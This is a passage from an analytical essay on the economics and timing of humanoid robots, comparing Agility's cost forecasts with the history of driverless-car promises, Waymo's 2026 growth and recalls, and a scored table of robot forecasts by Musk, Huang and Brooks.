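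Fang's estimate seems to conflict with HumanoidMegaHub's report that theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Both could be right, because one describes a whole year's demand and the other a single quarter's growth. But suppliers would rather tell a bank's analyst about sales to factories than about sales for entertainment, and a factory may buy a robot only to try it. Fang's categories also don't separate out research or data collection, so a robot that records demonstrations in a factory might count as factory demand even though it doesn't replace any labour.

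Government policy may also account for some orders. China's industry ministry and its regulator of state-owned companies want the country to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of ten thousand units by the end of 2026. A state-owned factory might therefore buy robots before they save it any money.

The formula for V doesn't apply to all these buyers. A university buys a robot so that people can program it, and a theme park buys one to attract an audience. A dancing robot that works for 20 minutes a day can pay for itself if enough people buy tickets.

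The formula does fit factory jobs, and robots look profitable in some of them. Nexithon cites a Xinhua report that sewing robots from the Chinese company Aitu separate pieces of fabric with 97% success and should pay for themselves in 18 months. PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial. It also cut the time for each seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. These are narrow, repetitive jobs in which the robot always has something to do. The results are encouraging on speed but give little evidence of how well one robot could move between jobs.

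### Cheaper robots or more useful ones

Supporters of humanoids reply that the robots are expensive today because so few are made. Agility expects the cost of parts for a Digit to fall from $150,000 to $75,000 once it builds 1,000 a year, and to $30,000 at 10,000 a year. It plans to redesign the actuators that move the joints, which make up about a quarter of the parts cost, use more standard components and get volume discounts. Its forecast requires the cost of parts to fall by about 24% each time annual output doubles between 1,000 and 10,000 robots.

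If Agility can build a robot with $30,000 of parts, each robot would cost it about $24,000 a year over five years, including installation and service. Agility could charge twice that and still cut the rent to $4,000 a month. At that rent, a robot as fast as a person would be worth renting if it worked at least 154 hours or so a month, which is less than one full-time shift. A robot half as fast would need to work about two shifts.

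Andy Wu of Harvard Business School, interviewed by Farrar (2026), thinks humanoid robots are a poor design for nearly every job but could still become cheaper than specialised robots if companies made millions of them. He points to smartphones, which are far more complex than barcode scanners yet cost less because manufacturers make more than a billion a year. He thinks companies would make millions of humanoids only if large numbers of households bought them.

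Ten thousand robots a year is already ambitious. Black notes that the United States has installed about 37,000 industrial robots a year over the past five years, so Agility's factory at full capacity would produce more than a quarter as many. Agility also needs large orders to make its robots cheaply, but it can't win those orders until the robots are cheap. Unitree became profitable by selling to laboratories and entertainers, who don't need the robots to save labour. Such buyers could also help other makers reach larger volumes.

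Higher production volume mainly lowers the purchase price, whereas better software could make the robot faster, give it more jobs to fill the day, and reduce the work of installing and supervising it. These improvements matter more than the price while robots do so little useful work. If a Digit works about 1,300 hours a year, near the middle of TMTPost's range, and does a third as much per hour as a worker who costs $26 an hour, its work is worth about $11,000 a year. Agility's installation and service costs come to $18,000 a year, so the robot would lose money even if its parts were free.

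The robot's useful output would have to rise more than fourfold to cover Agility's cost of $48,000 a year at launch, and about ninefold to justify the planned rent. This could happen without a dramatic breakthrough. A robot working 6,000 hours a year at 60% of a person's speed would do about $94,000 worth of work. That is a little less than the planned rent, but it would leave a good profit for both Agility and its customer if parts became as cheap as Agility hopes.

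## What driverless vehicles and past forecasts say about timing

Agility's plans depend on its robots doing several times as much useful work within a few years as they do now. Technology companies and car makers made similar promises about driverless cars in 2015 and 2016. Their deadlines have passed, so driverless cars are the closest thing to a finished test of such promises.

### The promises of 2015 and 2016

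Chris Urmson led Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. In a TED talk in March 2015, he said that his eldest son was 11 and would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years. He said his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen, which implied a deadline of late 2019.

In August 2016 Ford promised to have a mass-produced car with no steering wheel or pedals operating in a ride-hailing service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. He also expected private car ownership to almost disappear from big American cities by 2025.

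Urmson came closest. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, about a year after his deadline. But his son could do without a licence only if such cars went everywhere he wanted to go, and in most of the United States they still don't. Ford never put its car into service, and human drivers carried nearly all of Lyft's passengers in 2021. Urmson, Ford and Lyft were all badly wrong about when driverless cars would be common.

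Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some up to seven years earlier, and by his count none has come true.

The executives' 18 misses are closer to one large mistake than to 18 separate ones, because they were all forecasting the same technology, had seen the same demonstrations and were competing for the same engineers. The misses are therefore weaker evidence than 18 independent ones, which would suggest that such forecasts come true less than about 15% of the time. A 15% success rate would produce 18 independent misses in a row only about once in 20 tries.

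### Starsky, Argo AI and Cruise

Starsky Robotics, a trucking startup, tried to avoid the hardest part of automated driving by having its trucks drive themselves only on the highway, where conditions are fairly predictable. A person would steer them by remote control for "the first and last mile", a phrase SlashGear quotes from the company.

Starsky's founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote in a post-mortem that in 2016 the company became the first to earn money from real work by a street-legal vehicle with nobody behind the wheel. He also listed as firsts its truck's unmanned runs on a closed road in 2018 and on a live highway in 2019, followed by the company's closure in 2020. Image Sensors World's *Starsky Post-Mortem* (2020) excerpts his account.

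In FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics ends remote truck experiment, shuts down operations*, Seltz-Axmacher blames Starsky's closure on "timing, more than anything else". He thought investors had waited for AI breakthroughs that never came, then lost interest in practical plans like his, and that a recession in trucking made things worse. He also argued that each improvement in a learned driving system costs more than the last, because new examples of its mistakes become harder to find as it gets better. Brad Templeton, an early adviser to the company, adds in *Starsky Robotics is very open about why their robotruck company died* (2020) that Starsky's emphasis on safety won it little credit. Seltz-Axmacher also faulted the customers, saying in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Starsky Robotics Takes its Final Bow* (2020) that "trucking companies aren’t great technology customers."

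Blaming timing lets a founder keep believing in his plan, so what Starsky's founder says should be discounted somewhat. But he was right that the industry was years away from being a business. Aurora, which Urmson co-founded after leaving Google, started regular driverless freight runs in Texas only in 2025, six years after Starsky's truck drove itself on a public highway.

Ford announced a $1 billion investment in the self-driving car company Argo AI in 2017, and Volkswagen later invested at a valuation of more than $7 billion. In October 2022 both companies stopped funding it, and Argo closed. Inexperience is a poor explanation, because the founders had worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off, and that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to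 create the technology itself.

Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, got further. According to Brooks, it was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. In October 2023 a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, partly because the company hadn't been open about the dragging. General Motors halted the service and gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

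Ford and General Motors could both afford to keep funding driverless vehicles, but they judged that the money would earn more elsewhere. Alphabet made the same judgment when it stopped trying to turn Everyday Robots into a product after seven years.

### Waymo in 2026

Alphabet was more patient with Waymo, which has had its support since the project began in 2009. In late October 2026, Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 American cities with a Waymo service, and 15 more that the company listed as next. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. By September 2026 it was giving over 500,000 a week, according to MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026). (Waymo isn't the only company to have got this far. Baidu runs a large driverless taxi service in China.)

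Brooks cites an estimate of about 1,800 Waymo cars in August 2025. In late November 2026 the company recalled 4,488, so the fleet has roughly doubled each year. Waymo wants to grow faster, according to a report cited by Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, with targets of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. With a month left in 2026, it had little more than half of the 8,000.

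Whether Waymo makes money is much less certain. It raised $5.6 billion for its 2025 expansion and $16 billion in February 2026, then borrowed another $5 billion in the autumn. Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Waymo. It reports Waymo with several smaller businesses as "Other Bets", which lost $2.05 billion on sales of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

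Brooks put Waymo's yearly revenue at about $350 million around the start of 2026, when it was giving some 400,000 rides a week, or about $17 a ride. At that price, 500,000 rides a week would add roughly $110 million a quarter to the division's sales. Waymo may account for most of the division's loss or only part of it, but that revenue wouldn't cover much of the loss.

Waymo has also had to stop driving on freeways twice. It first stopped in May 2026, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars to update their software after more than a dozen incidents in which cars had entered lanes closed for construction (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). After Waymo returned to freeways, its cars entered closed lanes again. In one incident, three drove into a closed stretch of Highway 101 near San Francisco, though nobody was hurt. California banned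 Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere. When it recalled 4,488 cars later that month, it still had no final fix (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

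A closed lane is the sort of rare case that worried Seltz-Axmacher. Waymo had given more than 20 million rides by then and had already tried to fix this fault once.

### The people behind a driverless car

Waymo's cars still depend on people, and Brooks describes three groups of them in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff look through a car's cameras and can tell it, for example, to ignore a dead traffic light. Gig workers find jobs on an app called Honk and earn around $20 for tasks as small as closing a door a passenger left open.

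On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests that the remote staff fell behind. Cars waiting for replies blocked junctions and other traffic. Waymo suspended the service in the area and later changed the software so that cars would send requests less often.

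Average intervention rates don't show this problem. If each of 1,000 cars needs a minute of help every hour, 17 people can keep up. But if half of the cars need help at once, the same 17 people take about half an hour to answer them all, and the queue grows as new requests arrive. Holson assumed that one remote operator could look after 50 humanoids. That might work on an ordinary day but fail whenever a warehouse loses its wireless network or changes its packaging, because every robot would get stuck at the same time.

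Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless taxis make a profit.

### How far a car resembles a robot

Waymo arguably counts as a software-first company. It buys its vehicles from car makers, or designs them with one, and expects its advantage to come mostly from the driving system, though it also develops its own sensors. It is a strong counterexample to the idea that companies fail because they buy their machines. But the car industry had spent a century making cars reliable and cheap before Waymo bought any. Nobody has done that for humanoid robots, whose makers have much less experience.

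A car is also easier to control. Brooks counts three things a driving system must control (steering, power and braking), compared with around 80 joints in a humanoid with five-fingered hands. Roads have painted lines, signs and laws, while kitchens and warehouses have no common rules. A taxi ride is a single job with a well-known price, but developers of a general-purpose robot have to find jobs for it one at a time.

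On the other hand, a driving error at 60 miles an hour can kill someone, whereas a robot that drops a towel can pick it up. A wheeled robot behind a barrier can also stop and wait for help without blocking traffic. Companies may therefore be able to sell robots for simple jobs before they are as reliable as a driverless car must be, and improve them while customers pay. This is a good reason to expect useful narrow robots sooner than the history of driverless cars suggests. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose home robot, which would work around children, stairs and hot pans.

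### Robot forecasts and their results

Few robot forecasts are precise enough to score. The table lists some by Elon Musk of Tesla, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, Brooks, and the head of a humanoid robot company whom Brooks cites. Results are as of early December 2026.

| Date | Claim | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Musk: Tesla may be able to sell its Optimus humanoid to others | End of 2025 | Missed |
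| April 2025 | Musk: thousands of Optimus robots working in Tesla's factories | End of 2025 | Missed |
| April 2025 | Musk: a million Optimus robots a year in less than five years | April 2030 | Not yet due |
| October 2025 | Musk: 500 Tesla robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Missed. He cut the target in November to twice the original 30 |
| January 2026 | Musk: Tesla selling humanoids to the public | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
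| January 2025 | Huang: the "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics is just around the corner | No date | Too vague to score |
| March 2025 | Huang: humanoids in wide use in factories in less than five years | March 2030 | Not yet due |
| January 2026 | Huang: the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics is here | Already true, he said | Too vague to score |
| By January 2026 | Head of a humanoid company: humanoids in 10% of US households | 2030 | Not yet due |
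| January 2018 | Brooks: a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Missed. Waymo had one about eight years sooner, though with remote helpers |
| January 2018 | Brooks: driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Not yet due, but likely to hold |
| January 2018 | Brooks: a robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Not yet due, but likely to hold |
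| January 2018 | Brooks: dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Not yet due |
| 2025 | Brooks: robots' working dexterity still "pathetic" compared with human hands | Beyond 2036 | Not yet due |

Musk told investors in January 2026 that Optimus was still in research and development and wasn't doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories. Within days of missing his date for outside sales, he gave a new date almost two years after the old one. This is consistent with making forecasts partly to raise money and attract engineers, but also with an honest belief that each obstacle was the last.

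The household forecast is not due until 2030, but it already looks doubtful. A tenth of American households is about 13 million, and manufacturers worldwide will ship perhaps 55,000 humanoids in 2026. Even if every robot shipped after that went to a different American home, annual shipments would have to more than triple every year from 2027 to 2030 to reach that total.

Huang's claim about a "ChatGPT moment" can't be proven wrong, because he never said what would count as one. Brooks's prediction that the dexterity of working robots will still be "pathetic" in 2036 is also hard to test. He allows that it may improve markedly by then and still deserve the word, so he and his critics could both claim to have been right about the same robot hand.

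Brooks mostly forecasts that something will happen no earlier than a certain year, so he is right even if it never happens. Since new technology is usually late, a cautious person can build up a good record this way without knowing much about robots. A fairer test is whether anything arrived earlier than he said it would, and driverless taxis did. He accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like the one he expected no sooner than 2032. He adds that it isn't what people had promised, because it uses remote staff and the cars don't always stop where the passenger asks. Both points are true, but passengers can already ride in a car with no one else in it, which is most of what he said would take until 2032.

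He underestimated Waymo again in 2026. He expected it to expand from five cities to ten that year, and thought his forecast about 50 cities was safe because Waymo would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach that number. By November it was in 15 cities, so it would have to grow by a factor of 3.3, only slightly more than the threefold growth it managed in 2026. The forecast still looks safe, mainly because Waymo's own list of next cities would take it only to 30.

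Brooks predicted that by 2031 a major city would ban human drivers from part of its streets, and he now says that prediction is in grave danger. He also failed to foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 rocket launches, although he had made no forecast about them.

In 2018 he predicted that by 2020 the popular press would begin to run stories saying that the era of deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) was over. A prediction like this can be scored as correct even if the stories are wrong. Today's language models and robot models all use deep learning.

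### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks offered an explanation for bad forecasts in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026). He thinks people see one part of the process moving fast and assume the rest will keep up.

He estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Researchers published the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943 and settled on roughly today's version in 1960, but did not beat older image-recognition methods with it until 2012. After such a breakthrough, researchers often rush in and make a notable improvement every six months or so. Someone who first notices the field at that point will think it always moves that fast.

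Hype builds within months. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and a year later he could hardly find a bus without one.

Deployment at scale takes about 20 years even for software. Engineers at Bell Labs began the Unix operating system in 1969, a free version called Linux followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Machines take longer because somebody has to build the factories and the supply chain. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987. He rode in Waymo's predecessor in 2012 and in a Waymo in 2026, when the cars were still a tiny share of the city's traffic. (He writes that Waymo may run about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, but this looks like the national fleet. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites a Bloomberg breakdown that gives the city a little over 1,200.)

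Reshaping the economy, as electricity and container shipping did, takes more than 50 years of continuous deployment.

If Physical Intelligence's laundry folding in 2024 counts as a solid demonstration of general robot models, such robots would become common in the mid-2040s at the earliest and transform the economy in the 2070s. Brooks might think even those dates too early, since he doubts that humanoid companies have shown much practical work at all.

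A reader objected in a comment that these periods are getting shorter, especially with generative AI, and suggested ten years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake, as people had in all of his examples, and that the only reason to believe it was the wish to live at a special time. This is a poor answer because Brooks had picked slow examples, which can't show that nothing is fast. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had 800 million weekly users within three years, by OpenAI's count.

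Brooks's own essay offers a better reply, that software can spread to thousands of machines without a supply chain "if the machines already exist". People already had phones and computers when ChatGPT appeared, but nobody owns a humanoid robot that just needs better software. He could also reply that people start using chatbots long before their employers reorganise work around them.

The Falcon 9 is harder for him to explain, because it is a large and dangerous machine. It flew 46 times in its first eight years and had reached 582 launches by the start of 2026. Brooks calculates a growth rate of 38% a year, which he calls very high for a complex technology. (It helped that about half of the launches carried SpaceX's own cargo, so the company didn't have to wait for customers.)

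Even growth this fast takes a long time to matter from a small start. By Brooks's figures there are about 260 million cars in the United States, and Waymo's 4,488 are less than 0.002% of them. Waymo would need about 20 years to reach 1% of American cars at 38% growth a year, or about nine if it keeps doubling every year. Even if the reader is right that the period has halved, driverless taxis would still be a small part of American traffic in the mid-2030s. They would carry more than 1% of the passengers, since a taxi makes many more trips a day than a private car.

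### The argument from past failures

Sceptics about general-purpose robots often rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Similar claims failed before.
2. Today's claims come from people with similar incentives.
3. Nothing relevant has changed.

They conclude that today's claims will probably fail too.

The history of driverless cars supports the claim that past forecasts got the dates wrong, but not the stronger claim that such technology never arrives. Someone who dismissed every forecast in 2016 would have been right about Ford and Lyft but wrong to dismiss Waymo.

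A startup that needs another round of funding before it has customers usually still does better with a bold promise than with a modest one. But Brooks quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal story in which several heads of humanoid robot companies tried to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave, whose robots fold laundry, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, a handheld computer that Apple launched long before the technology was good enough. These remarks deserve more weight than the usual forecasts because such companies have little to gain from making them. Brooks's warnings need some discounting too, since he sells competing robots.

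Incentives also support a weaker conclusion than sceptics sometimes draw from them. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that useful general-purpose robots will arrive within five years. Suppose also that founders would announce them confidently 90% of the time if they were really coming, and 80% of the time if they weren't. Hearing the announcement should then raise the 20% to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82,

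or about 22%. The announcement is nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't lower the chance. A person who learns that founders always exaggerate should stop listening to founders and look at something else, such as failure rates and repeat orders.

The remaining premise, that nothing relevant has changed, is false as it stands. Companies can now train robots from recordings, which Rethink couldn't do when it relied on software to correct for Baxter's springs.

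Parts are also cheaper, which removes one reason Willow Garage never found a market. Cheaper parts help a company less if its main costs are installation and support.

Larger funding is the weakest of the proposed differences. Driverless car companies also had plenty of money, and General Motors spent $10 billion on Cruise, more than almost any robot company has raised. Waymo's advantage was an owner that kept funding it for 17 years. Some of today's robot companies have similar owners, such as Boston Dynamics with Hyundai, but most depend on investors who want their money back within ten years.

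A sceptic can repair the argument by saying that the obstacles that caused most of the delay have not changed. Rare failures still take a long time to find, customers still need someone to install the robot, and full-sized humanoids still fall over when they lose power. This version is much easier to defend, but it faces a different objection, that AI has started to improve far faster than it did in 2016.

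### What carries over from mathematics and software

Within about two years, AI went from struggling with hard research mathematics to solving problems that had been open for decades. It also now writes much of the code at the leading AI companies. Hardly anyone forecast this in 2016, and sceptics who argued from earlier disappointments in AI would have been badly wrong. People who doubt robots might be wrong in the same way.

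Progress has been this fast partly because computers can check the answers. A program can verify a formal proof, and a test shows within seconds whether new code works. A model can therefore make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, at little cost and without breaking anything. A robot that attempts 60 tasks an hour around the clock needs almost two years to make a million attempts. A hundred robots could do it in a week, but somebody would have to reset the objects, repair the grippers and judge which attempts had succeeded. Simulation can recover some of the speed, though it helps more with walking than with skilled use of the hands.

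Other gains carry over more directly. Reading an instruction, breaking a job into steps and recognising an unfamiliar object are much the same problems for a robot as for a chatbot, and robot models already build on networks that learned these skills from the web. Models that write good code can also help connect a robot to other systems, such as a warehouse's order system, and could help engineers design motors or trace faults.

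GPT-6 Astra's abilities carried over only partly to physical robots. It can do research-level mathematics, and it was good at picking things up with a robot, but it never managed to insert a plug. Understanding what a plug is for wasn't enough for it to work out how hard to push or what to do when the pins caught on the edge of the socket.

How much AI can shorten the wait depends on how much of the wait is for software. If software takes up a share f of the time and AI makes that part k times faster, the total falls to

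(1 − f) + f/k

of what it was. Take the ten years that Brooks allows between a laboratory demonstration and a product, and suppose that half of it goes on software. If AI makes the software ten times faster to develop, the ten years shrink to five and a half. If AI makes it a thousand times faster, they shrink only to about five, because parts still have to wear out in tests, inspectors still have to visit sites, and factories still take years to build. If software is 90% of the work, though, a tenfold gain cuts ten years to less than two.

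Nobody knows how much of the work software can't speed up, and Brooks and the robot-model companies probably disagree most about this. Agility's loose cable and missing emergency stop suggest the share is large. Physical Intelligence could cite the rate at which its robots completed Holson's chores as evidence that it is smaller.

Waymo provides some evidence from outside robotics. Its parent company also owns Google DeepMind, so it has access to some of the best AI. In June 2026 it had a clear fault to fix, recordings of every incident, and thousands of cars it could update remotely. In late November it still had no final fix for closed freeway lanes. Waymo may have spent some of that time proving that a fix was safe rather than developing one. A company with humanoids working near people would have to do similar testing.
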